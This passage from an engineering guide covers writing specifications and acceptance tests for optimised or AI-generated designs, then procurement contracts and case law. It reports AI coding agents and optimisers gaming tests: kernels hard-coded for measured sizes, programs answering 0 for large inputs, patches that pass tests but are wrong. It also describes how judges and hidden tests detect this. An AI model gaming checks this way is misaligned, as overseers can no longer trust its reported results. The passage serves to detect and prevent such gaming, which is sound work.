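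An engineer can also use the optimiser to search for the worst bracket that still meets every requirement, such as the one that vibrates most. If that bracket is unacceptable, the specification needs another requirement. This helps find gaps before anyone depends on the specification.

### A mounting bracket, rewritten line by line

The following specification, invented for illustration, is for a bracket that holds a 4 kg control unit on the frame of a delivery van. The bracket's purpose is to keep the unit in place and its connector undamaged for 15 years, while letting a mechanic replace the unit.

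| Weak line | What an optimiser could do | Rewritten line |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the mass. | Sacrifice any unlisted quality to save a gram | The lightest bracket that meets every line below shall win. If others are within 5 g of it, the cheapest of these shall win. |
| The bracket shall carry 200 N. | Carry it straight down, at one point | While the unit is mounted, the bracket shall carry each load up to 200 N, in each direction, at each point within 20 mm of the unit's centre of mass. |
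| The stress shall stay below yield. | Use thin members that buckle, or that crack after a year | Under each of these loads, the stress shall be at most half the yield strength. The buckling load shall be at least three times the applied load. After 10 million cycles of ±60 N, the bracket shall have no crack longer than 1 mm. |
| The bracket shall not vibrate. | Ignore it, since nobody can score it | While the unit is mounted, the lowest natural frequency shall be at least 60 Hz. |
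| The bracket shall fit the existing holes. | Lean on a nearby pipe or block the connector | The bracket shall touch only the frame's mounting face, the two bolts and the unit. It shall leave 60 mm clear in front of the connector. |
| The bracket shall suit outdoor use. | Meet every limit at 20 °C only | The bracket shall meet each line at temperatures from −30 to 70 °C, and again after 500 hours of salt spray. |
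| The bracket shall be easy to make. | Include members thinner than the workshop can cut | Each member shall be at least 2 mm thick. The bracket shall meet each line with its free surfaces moved inwards by 0.1 mm, and again outwards by 0.1 mm. It shall cost at most €15 in a batch of 500. |
| (No line) | Rely on both bolts staying tight | If one bolt works loose, then the bracket shall hold the unit under a load of 80 N. |

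The 5 g margin in the first line stops the search from rewarding differences that may be only simulation noise. Several cells contain more than one sentence because INCOSE wants each requirement to cover a single property, which makes it clear which requirement failed.

There is no separate limit on how far the bracket bends, because the frequency limit already covers this. If the unit behaves like a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, its frequency is

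f = √(k/m) / 2π.

For a 4 kg unit to have a natural frequency of 60 Hz, the stiffness k must be about 570 newtons per millimetre, so a load of 200 N through the centre of mass moves the unit by about 0.35 mm. A displacement limit of 0.5 mm would therefore not restrict the design any further for such loads.

Some assumptions remain. The simulation treats the van's frame as rigid, but a real frame flexes and lowers the bracket's natural frequency, so someone has to measure the bracket on a real van. The engineer might accept the risk of a collision if a garage would replace the bracket afterwards anyway. It is harder to accept the risk of a mechanic using the unit as a step, which puts about 800 N on a bracket designed for 200 N. The engineer could raise the design load or put the unit out of reach.

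None of these lines prescribes a shape. A lattice, a folded plate and a single curved arm could all win.

### The case for an unconstrained search

The main objection to this method is that nobody can list every condition a product depends on, and that a long list rules out the unusual designs that make optimisation worthwhile.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues about proxy rewards, which are scores that stand in for what somebody really wants. Unless the proxy or the true reward is constant, or both rank everything identically, some change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The proof doesn't show that a search will find such a change or that the loss will be large, so many imperfect scores can still be good enough for designing a part such as a bracket.

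*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about machine learning and argues that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. It mentions algorithm-designed quantum-optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. A constraint based on what those researchers believed possible would have excluded these experiments.

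Thompson's tone detector is the strongest example. He left out the conventional design rules on purpose. A sensible list of constraints would have required a clock, which would have prevented the search from finding this circuit. Nobody could have written an exception for the useful physical effects, because nobody knew in advance what they would be.

But whether a constraint rules out good designs depends on what it restricts. The word "solid" in the strut's specification restricted the shape and ruled out a tube with less than a sixth of the mass. "The strut shall carry 10 kN without buckling" restricts the result and excludes only struts that would collapse. Requirements on results also prevent problems that nobody has listed. The closed metal box excludes the radio, the attached oscilloscope and the soldering iron on the next bench, even if whoever specified it had not thought of all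 three.

Thompson and Layzell's later experiment tested this on the tone detector by requiring it to work on four chips without prescribing how. The new circuit worked on all four, but it apparently no longer used the unusual physics, perhaps partly because it had a clock. So even a requirement on results may remove what a researcher finds most interesting, though a modem manufacturer would lose nothing. A researcher looking for new effects has good reason to leave the constraints out, as long as someone tests the result against a full specification before it goes into a product.

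Constraints can also keep a search from finding a good design that satisfies all of them, if the search can reach it only through designs that violate some. A lenient scoring formula, such as Layzell's, which gave credit for any output at all, lets the search pass through those designs, and strict acceptance criteria can still reject them at the end.

### Treating the specification as evidence

Another approach accepts that the list will be incomplete and changes how the optimiser uses it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot is also given the situations the designer had in mind when writing the reward. If two possible goals would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the written reward is not evidence of which one the designer meant.

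They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the situations they considered:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the average value, under the true goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. The robot draws a sample of goals from this distribution and chooses the route with the highest worst-case value across them.

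The strut shows the principle, though it is not one of their experiments. Suppose a workshop has only made struts shorter than 16 cm and has always specified a stress limit alone. Adding a buckling limit would not have changed those rods, so the workshop's past specifications don't show whether it cares about buckling. For a 1 m strut, the stress limit alone gives a cross-section of 40 mm², and adding the buckling limit raises it to 252 mm². Only the thicker rod satisfies both specifications, so a cautious optimiser chooses it or asks which specification applies.

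Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The designer wrote a reward for a map of dirt and grass, but the test map also contained 5% lava. A robot that optimised the reward as written sometimes drove through the lava, while the cautious robot avoided it reliably in the simplest version. The method still helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the known terrain types, because it could misclassify lava as the target.

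The method has the same weakness as a long list of constraints, because it avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. If all of the workshop's earlier struts were solid, the method would avoid the tube. It also considers only the goals that somebody has listed as possible, so if preventing buckling is not one of them, it will select the thin rod again.

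They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to handling misspecified objectives, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method to ask them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) added new features to the environments with each batch. It also compared two kinds of caution: planning for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement among them.

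More recent work applies the caution during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward, instead of against one fixed proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the agent learn less from situations where the reward is likely wrong.

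This research concerns agents that choose a series of actions, so its results do not carry over directly to brackets and circuits. Its methods also require someone to supply the possible goals, or to know how closely the proxy follows the true goal. Yang and Wang's clarification method is the nearest equivalent for structures, and it too requires a list of possible readings. An engineer who can reach the customer may find it quicker to ask what they meant.

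## How to design acceptance tests for an optimised design

Engineers use an acceptance test to decide whether a finished design goes into use. Rerunning the evaluator from the search is the easiest test, but a second good score is weak evidence that the design works, because the design was selected for scoring well on that evaluator.

### What a reused test can still certify

Each result that the evaluator returns gives the optimiser some information about the test conditions. Gallego proves a limit on how far this can inflate a score. Let N be the number of test conditions, drawn at random from those the product will meet, and let k be the total feedback in bits. (A bare "better" or "worse" is one bit.) If B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, then with probability at least 1 − β no candidate's measured average exceeds its true average by more than

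r = B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

When k is large, the possible overstatement r grows as √(k/N), so twice the feedback needs twice as many conditions for the same guarantee.

The proof works by counting designs. A deterministic optimiser that receives k bits can try only about 2ᵏ different designs, and that list is fixed before anyone draws the conditions. For any one design on the list, the average over N random conditions is very unlikely to have a large error. Adding up these small probabilities over the whole list gives the formula, which holds regardless of the optimiser's skill or purpose.

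For a search with ten rounds of one-bit feedback, three test conditions and 95% confidence, the formula gives r = 1.33B. This is more than the whole range of scores, so the final score provides no guarantee. Certifying it to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 conditions. The GPU searches also used three conditions, but they returned exact speeds instead of single bits, which raises the number needed to about 67,000. By the same reasoning, a fresh test used once, on one finished design, needs only about 150 conditions.

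These figures describe the worst case, but Gallego also shows that a program can approach it if it can detect which condition it is running under. In a simulated example with 48 conditions, six comparisons were enough to inflate the score by 14% of its range, with no real improvement. A bracket can't detect which load case is being applied, so its score will probably be inflated less. Most of the GPU gains were real, but it was impossible to tell which ones from the search scores alone.

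### Keeping the conditions secret

A held-out test uses conditions and results that the optimiser never sees. It stops being held-out once somebody acts on the result. For example, if an engineer sends a failed design back to the search, the search gets feedback even if the engineer reports only that the design failed, so the next version needs to be tested under new conditions.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which language models wrote patches, small changes meant to fix a fault in a program, for 449 programming tasks. The models then revised the patches using the results of automatically generated tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that passed them and failed the withheld tests rose from 50 to 64. Wrong patches therefore made up 14 of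 the net gain of 22. With GPT-4o, they made up 13 of 22. Revision produced some more correct patches, but far fewer than the results of the generated tests suggested.

Secret conditions also have to be hard to guess. A problem size drawn from 100,000 possible values is much safer than a cryptographic modulus from a short public list, which is easy to guess. Gallego proves that if a program contains special code for L named values, and the most likely value has probability μ, the inflation is at most proportional to L√μ. Two GPU kernels had fast code for the powers of two that the search measured, but failed at the hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536.

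The proof doesn't cover designs tuned to a whole range of values or to the statistics of the test data. For those designs, the test data itself has to vary. For a mechanical part, the tester can draw load directions at random after the search has finished, so they can't leak into the search.

A held-out test should also measure the quantity the search optimised, because most of the GPU kernels that failed to transfer still gave correct answers.

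### Patches that passed their tests

Weak acceptance tests were a problem in research on automatic program repair long before language models. The developers of GenProg, the evolutionary system that once "repaired" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, reported fixes for 55 of 105 faults in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these fixes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that for 37 of the 55 faults, no patch gave the right output even on the tests it was supposed to have passed. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the other 18 faults.

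Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It found passing patches for 27 faults and correct patches for three, more than GenProg in both cases.

When GenProg was rerun with better tests, it produced no patches at all. One likely reason is that the changes it could make included few correct patches. Even tests that reject bad designs can't make a search find good ones.

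Language models write much better patches, but some wrong ones still pass the tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. They found that about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 16 in 18, because the faults, programs and checks were all different.

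Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit of 877 passing patches for the same benchmark. Running all of the projects' existing tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' own fix flagged 260 as suspicious. Reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide about the other 51, because a difference from the developers' fix is a fault only if it violates a requirement.

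### Who writes the tests, and how to test them

If the designer also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both the design and the tests. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own formal specification for each issue and check its patch against that, but it resolved no more issues than it did without a specification. When it received a correct specification, its success rate rose from 85% to 95%. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour. Someone other than the designer should therefore write the acceptance tests, working from the requirements and the note about their purpose.

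Tests based on an existing design can introduce a different error by rejecting correct designs that don't resemble it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthening tests by writing plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests that reject them. Wu and colleagues report that in 53 of 500 tasks the new tests depended on details of the developers' fix, so a correct patch written differently could fail. After they repaired or removed those tests, the rest rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. An optimised design is even more likely to differ from the reference, so its tests should check only the requirements.

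Planted faults show whether the tests work, and many test benches for digital circuits miss a large share of them. Catching one known fault isn't enough to show that the tests are reliable. In a benchmark that Wu and colleagues describe, the best set-up produced tests that distinguished the faulty program from the repaired one in 59% of tasks, but the tests also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9% of tasks.

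The optimiser can supply realistic faults for checking the acceptance tests. The engineer deletes one limit from the specification, runs the search again and gives the resulting design to the testers. If that design breaks the deleted limit and still passes, the tests have a gap. These faults are closer than random code changes to what a search would exploit. If the design happens to satisfy the deleted limit, the trial doesn't show whether the tests would catch a violation.

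### When a reviewer does better than a hidden test

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that held-out tests added little once a language model had read the code. This seems to conflict with the GPU study, which depended on held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A second language model read the problem and the final program and decided whether the program was a legitimate attempt.

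On the clearly stated problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no case known to the researchers. The hidden tests were less accurate. Of the fourteen programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four had only ordinary mistakes, such as running too slowly. Three other programs took shortcuts and passed every test. One such shortcut solves small inputs properly and answers 0 for all large ones, which works when 0 is the answer to most of the large test cases.

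Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies chose their hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets had the same gaps. Gallego picked a configuration whose size, modulus or data distribution differed from the measured ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly tested large programs with visible tests that exercised features one at a time and hidden tests that combined them. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length.

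The failures also differed in how easily a reader of the code could spot them. Anyone who reads a program can see a list of hard-coded answers. But a reader would be unlikely to notice that a subroutine overflowed the GPU's fastest memory, which slowed down one of Gallego's kernels, or that a constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion, which made another fail.

The evidence for the judge is thin as well. There were only 12 gamed programs to find, and people mostly reviewed programs that some automatic check had already flagged, so one that got past every check would have counted as legitimate. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on 517 artificial records of coding sessions, in which the gaming was meant to be subtle. The best judge scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when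 it could compare several. (The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.)

It makes sense to use both hidden tests and reviewers, and to choose hidden tests that differ from the visible ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also suggests using both in its 2025 guidance on cheating in evaluations. It found that its language-model reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution. A reviewer with the drawing of a bracket will notice a paper-thin wall but can't see the bracket's natural frequency.

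### Qualifying a simulator before the search

Engineers can check a simulator before they optimise on it. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, scores the same designs with a cheap simulator and a more trusted reference, and computes

regret = max s_ref(d) − s_ref(d_cheap).

Here s_ref is the reference score, the maximum is over all designs d, and d_cheap is the design that scores best in the low-compute simulator. The regret is the quality lost by using the low-compute simulator to choose the design. Dividing it by the gap between the best and worst reference scores gives a number from 0 to 1.

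Suppose an engineer wants a bracket with a high natural frequency and makes 50 trial designs. A detailed model predicts frequencies between 34 and 74 Hz for these designs, and 58 Hz for the one that the fast model ranks first. The regret is 74 − 58 = 16 Hz, or 0.4 of the range.

Flynn applied this to genetic circuits, in which genes inside a cell switch one another on and off like logic gates. The study covered 21,362 designs built from five libraries of measured gates. The average regret across 72 comparisons was 0.37, and regret was zero in only six. Choosing designs at random would give about 0.54, so the low-compute simulator was only somewhat better than chance.

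A simulator can be good for one quantity and useless for another. For a library of yeast gates, the average regret was 0.11 for the quality of the output signal and 0.80 for how much the circuit slowed the cell's growth. The simulator has no term for the load on the cell. Flynn labels a simulator "safe" for a given use if the worst regret is zero, "caution" if it is at most 0.35, and "unsafe" above that, though the 0.35 threshold is only a convention. Of the 60 uses that could be labelled from the data, 41 were unsafe.

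When the simulator is bad, a longer search leads to worse designs. In one experiment, language models optimised the same circuits for a score that takes little compute, and Flynn checked the results on two references. More search raised the regret of the chosen designs from 0.56 to 0.67 where the simulator had high regret, and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.20 where the simulator had none.

Two obvious fixes worked poorly. One was to score each design cautiously across several versions of the simplified simulator with slightly different parameters. This improved 61 of 608 choices and worsened 137, probably because every version left out the same physics. A second model is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's simplifications. The other fix was to learn a correction from designs scored in both the simplified simulator and the more detailed one. For signal quality, the correction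 worked well on ordinary designs but sometimes did worse than guessing a constant value on the high-scoring designs that an optimiser tends to select.

Re-scoring the top designs with the slow reference worked better than using either the fast simulator or the reference alone. With the same total computation, choosing by the simulator alone left an average excess regret of 0.305, and using only the reference left 0.034. Searching with the simulator and spending 34% of the computation on re-scoring its top designs left 0.016. Flynn chose the 34% using the same data, so it may work less well elsewhere.

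The reference was itself a model, built from laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody measured a whole circuit. The main calculation also ignored the order of the gates within a circuit. In the worst case, accounting for order cut the regret from 0.999 to 0.12. Most engineers can't score every possible design as Flynn did, so they should add the best designs from a few short searches to their sample. These designs come from the regions the optimiser is moving towards, which a random sample may miss. Engineers should then test a physical part, because it is subject to any physics the model leaves out.

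### How many units to test

A physical test covers only the units and surroundings that the tester chose, as Thompson's tone detector showed. If a product fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so n passes with no failures put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty passes give an upper bound of about 10%, and a bound of 1% takes 300. For small n, the approximation is slightly too high. The bound for ten passes is 26%, not 30%.

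The rule holds only for units and conditions like those sampled, and only for a single attempt. A design that fails 10% of the time has a 4.7% chance of passing all 29 tests. If a company tries ten such designs in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 38%.

Testing more units from one batch doesn't help much if batches differ. Suppose the standard deviation of a bracket's natural frequency is 3 Hz between batches and 1 Hz within a batch. The average of ten brackets from one batch then has a standard error of √(3² + 1²/10), or 3.0 Hz. With two brackets from each of five batches, the standard error falls to √(3²/5 + 1²/10), or 1.4 Hz. The same applies to suppliers. Tests should also include random temperatures and loads inside the range as well as the extremes, as Drela's bumpy aerofoils showed.

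Measured values give more information than pass/fail results. If ten brackets average 66 Hz with a standard deviation of 1.2 Hz, and frequencies follow a normal distribution, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of such brackets are above 66 − 3.98 × 1.2 = 61.2 Hz, where 3.98 is the factor for ten units from standard tables. Ten passes alone would be consistent with a quarter of such brackets failing.

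### Results that are too good

Testers should investigate a surprisingly good result before accepting it. They can compare it to a physical limit, repeat the measurement with different equipment and fresh inputs, and ask the designer to explain where the gain comes from. NIST considers an evaluation invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no written rule.

Ordinary results need the full acceptance test too, because testing only suspicious results would catch only the spectacular cases. One of the GPU kernels that failed its hidden test had gained just 9% in the search, which nobody would have questioned.

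### A test plan for the bracket

The bracket holds a 4 kg control unit on a van's frame. A test engineer who did not work on the design writes the test plan from the specification and its purpose note. The bracket counts are illustrative.

| Stage | Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Score 50 varied brackets, and the winners of short trial searches, in the fast model and a detailed one | The lightest bracket that meets every limit in the fast model also meets them in the detailed model |
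| Choosing a winner | Re-score the 20 lightest designs in the detailed model, with a flexible van frame and all surfaces moved by 0.1 mm each way | The lightest design that meets every limit goes forward |
| Secret loads, simulated | Apply 200 N to the chosen design in 60 random directions, at random allowed points and temperatures | It meets the stress and buckling limits every time |
| Frequency, 20 real brackets | Mount each with its unit on a real van and measure it at −30, 20 and 70 °C | For each workshop and temperature, the average minus 3.98 standard deviations is at least 60 Hz |
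| Strength, 6 of the 20 | Apply 400 N in new secret directions, hot and cold | No permanent bend |
| Fatigue, 6 others | Apply 10 million cycles of ±60 N | No crack longer than 1 mm |
| Corrosion, 4 others | Spray with salt water for 500 hours, then repeat the frequency and strength tests | At least 60 Hz and no permanent bend |
| Loose bolt, last 4 | Slacken one bolt and apply 80 N | The unit stays in place |
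| Use | A mechanic who has not seen the bracket replaces the unit | The connector is undamaged and nothing else had to come off |

The 20 brackets come from two workshops, ten from each, and are made from several batches of metal. Measuring their frequency does not damage them, so the same brackets can go on to the other tests.

The first stage tests for broken limits rather than regret because the objective is mass, which is rarely wrong in a simulation. The secret loads are applied only after the winner is chosen, since using them to choose among 20 designs would make them part of the search. Sixty passes mean that fewer than about 5% of such loads would make the design break a limit.

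The strength test uses 400 N because the specification limits stress to half the yield strength at 200 N. Stress is proportional to load, so a bracket that meets the limit should still spring back at twice the load. The 600 N buckling limit is checked only in the detailed model, not in a physical test, because the metal may yield below that load.

The fatigue test is the weakest part of the plan. At 30 cycles per second, each bracket takes almost four days to test, and even if all six pass, the failure rate could be as high as 39%. The tester could learn more by raising the load to ±90 N. If all six survive, cracks at ±60 N are much less likely, although estimating how much less requires a model of fatigue life.

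Before the real brackets arrive, the testers try the test plan on faulty ones. They ask the designer for the lightest bracket without a frequency limit, the lightest without a fatigue limit and so on, and check that the plan rejects each one that violates the limit that was left out. If the real bracket later fails a test, its secret loads go to the designer for use in the next search, and the test engineer draws new loads for the redesigned bracket.

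## How to buy AI-generated designs

When a company orders a design from a supplier, the supplier's optimiser searches for the cheapest design that meets the contract's text and passes its tests, and the supplier keeps the saving. Even an honest supplier can deliver a bracket that cracks, because it may not know about the flaw either. An engineer who runs the search can compare the chosen design with the rejected ones and notice where it is worse, but a buyer usually sees only the finished part. If the part fails because a constraint was left unstated, who pays depends on the wording of the contract and the country's law.

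### Bonuses for measured work

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides his effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how much attention he pays to detail. His pay is

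αx + β,

where x is his measured performance, α the bonus rate and β a fixed fee.

In the model, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and divide them as the owner asks, and the job is worthless if he pays no attention to detail. If the owner offers any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all his effort into that, because only that work earns him extra money. The best contract therefore pays no such bonus (α = 0), even though the owner values punctuality.

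If the two tasks compete only partly, some bonus is worthwhile. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work he drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds of work are worth €10 a unit and he drops half a unit, the best bonus is €5 per unit of measured work. If the unmeasured work is worth €20 a unit instead, the best bonus is zero.

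A weaker bonus makes a person less single-minded, but halving an optimiser's only objective changes nothing, because the lightest design still scores best. Weaker incentives do affect the company that runs the optimiser. A van maker that pays €1 for every gram saved gives its supplier a reason to search longer and use up every tolerance. A fixed price for any bracket under 400 g removes that reason once the bracket weighs 399 g. The supplier will still want to cut its own costs, so the other limits remain necessary.

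In the earlier bracket example, the buyer orders the lightest design that meets every requirement, which creates a very strong incentive to cut mass. This suits a buyer who can test every requirement, but one whose fatigue tests are weak would do better to set a maximum mass and not reward designs for going below it.

Ownership also affects how strong an incentive can safely be. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its value himself. A long warranty puts a part's supplier in a similar position, since the supplier pays if the part wears out early. In the model, this kind of arrangement becomes less attractive as the asset's future value becomes more uncertain. This is a problem for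 buyers of unusual designs, which most need a warranty but are also the hardest to price one for.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

A contract cannot cover everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise has no terms for rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop, even though it looks complete. People leave such gaps because they fail to think of something, because drafting costs money, or because a court could not check the condition.

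Some gaps in a specification are deliberate. A party that knows a condition is missing may keep quiet because mentioning it would weaken its bargaining position. A supplier that has run an optimiser on the draft is likely to know more about the gaps than the buyer does.

Law and custom fill many of these gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, both rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, while the worker walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she could be charged for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like hers implied terms.

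Implied contract terms affect an optimised design only if someone puts them into the evaluator, even when the optimiser is a language model trained on a lot of legal text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, writing mainly about systems trained on a reward, conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms, but they offer no experiment.

A court can still enforce an implied term after a failure by making the supplier pay. The threat of having to pay gives the supplier's engineers a reason to write customary requirements into the constraints before the search begins, but only if the law puts the risk on the supplier.

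### A sewer built to the Navy's drawings

The main US rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A brick sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans required him to move a section of it and prescribed the new section's size, material and position. He built the new section as drawn, and the government accepted it.

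About a year later, heavy rain fell at high tide. The sewer burst in several places and flooded the excavation. Investigators found that a dam in a connecting sewer had diverted most of the water into Spearin's section. The dam was not on any of the plans, and neither side had known about it.

Restoring the sewer would have cost about $3,875, but Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the danger. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Navy cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered the money he had spent and not been paid back, and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

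By prescribing the sewer's design, the government had implicitly promised that the design would be adequate. The contract required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but the Court held that these general duties did not oblige him to judge whether the plans would achieve their purpose. In Zave and Jackson's notation, K contained the false assumption that the connecting sewer was clear, and the government bore the loss because it had prescribed S.

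The result depends on whether the buyer uses a design specification, which prescribes how to make the product, or a performance specification, which states what the product must achieve and leaves the design to the supplier. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims quotes the usual definitions in a footnote. Under a performance specification, the bidder uses "his ingenuity" to choose the means and takes responsibility for that choice. A design specification is a "road map" that the contractor has to follow.

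The Spearin warranty does not cover performance specifications. In *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), a contractor had agreed to design and build an Army Reserve Center in Maryland for a fixed price, working from general requirements and conceptual drawings. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld a decision to refuse the contractor extra money. The key question was how much discretion the contractor had.

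### One prescriptive line in a performance contract

A contract can contain both design and performance specifications. Balfour Beatty, a construction company, had a design-build contract with the US government, whose documents described the supplied drawings as "conceptual in nature". One drawing required the company to "match existing building foundations", which were 18 inches thick. According to ConstructionRisk's *Spearin Doctrine Applied to Design-Build Contract* (2026), a contract board treated this line as a performance specification, but the appeal court found the wording definite enough to be a design specification, so the government had impliedly warranted the thickness of the slab. The decision, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts.

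Such disputes rarely reach a published judgment. *Who bears the risk of errors in design-build bridging documents* (2025), a column in the American Society of Civil Engineers' magazine, counts only a handful of cases in 30 years about errors in the partial designs that buyers give to bidders. The company that designed and built the project won most of them, even where the contract barred it from relying on those designs.

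These cases give buyers a legal reason to leave the shape of a part open. LexBlog's *Differentiating Between Design and Performance Specifications* (2025) lists detailed measurements, tolerances and named materials as typical of a design specification. If the van maker orders a bracket "3 mm thick, in this alloy" and it cracks, a US court may well hold the van maker responsible. A requirement for a natural frequency of at least 60 Hz lets the supplier decide how to meet it. The requirement for members at least 2 mm thick falls between the two, because it prescribes a measurement but lets the supplier make every member thicker.

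None of these cases settles who is responsible when a buyer requires the supplier to optimise a design on the buyer's simulation model and the model is wrong. If the van maker did this, the supplier could argue, by analogy with Spearin, that the van maker had warranted the model. The van maker could reply that the supplier chose the shape. The safest course for the van maker is to offer the model as information only, require the supplier to check it, and state separately what the real bracket must do. Even that may not be enough, since Spearin's contract also told him to check the plans.

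### Foundations that followed a faulty standard

British courts are harder on suppliers. The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). The contractor MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth for the energy company E.ON. Each foundation had a steel pile just over 4 m across, driven into the seabed. A steel sleeve weighing about 120 tonnes fitted over the top of the pile, and grout filled the gap.

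Two of E.ON's technical requirements turned out to conflict. The contractor had to follow J101, an international standard published by the certification agency DNV, and the design had to "ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

J101's equation for how firmly the grout grips the steel by friction used the height of the irregularities on the steel surface. The standard set this height at 0.00037 times the pile's radius, or about 0.75 mm for these piles, which was about ten times too high. With that value, the calculated grip was more than enough, so the contractor left out shear keys, the ridges that stop the grout from sliding.

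DNV, the publisher of the standard, then evaluated and approved the design. It did not yet know about the error either, so its evaluation repeated the first one's mistake, just as rechecking a checkerboard structure with the same four-node elements would.

The contractor finished in February 2009. Similar connections at a Dutch wind farm started to slip that year, and DNV found the error and warned the industry in September. The sleeves at Robin Rigg began to slip in April 2010. The two companies agreed on a repair cost of €26.25 million and asked the courts who should pay it.

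The trial judge found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent but was liable because it had promised foundations fit for their purpose. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, calling the sentence requiring a 20-year lifetime "too slender a thread" to support such a promise. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's finding of liability.

The court first relied on a clause in E.ON's requirements that described them as minimum requirements and made the contractor responsible for identifying any area that needed a stricter one. So if two requirements differed, the stricter one applied. The contractor could have met both by assuming a smoother surface than J101 did. The court added that it would have reached the same conclusion without the clause.

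The court concluded that a contractor who agrees to both a design and a result generally takes the risk that the design cannot produce the result, though it accepted that some contracts will read differently. Older cases supported this conclusion. In 1886 a manufacturer had to pay for defective iron cylinders although the customer's design made the defect unavoidable. A Scottish shipbuilder was liable for a ship that could not carry 1,800 tons, although no ship built to the approved model could have carried that much.

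The buyer bore the cost of the false assumption in Spearin, but the contractor bore it in an 1876 case with very similar facts, about Blackfriars Bridge in London. The iron caissons prescribed for the bridge's piers did not work, and the contractor had to change the plan at its own expense. The House of Lords refused to find any implied promise that the bridge could be built as specified.

### How long the promise lasts

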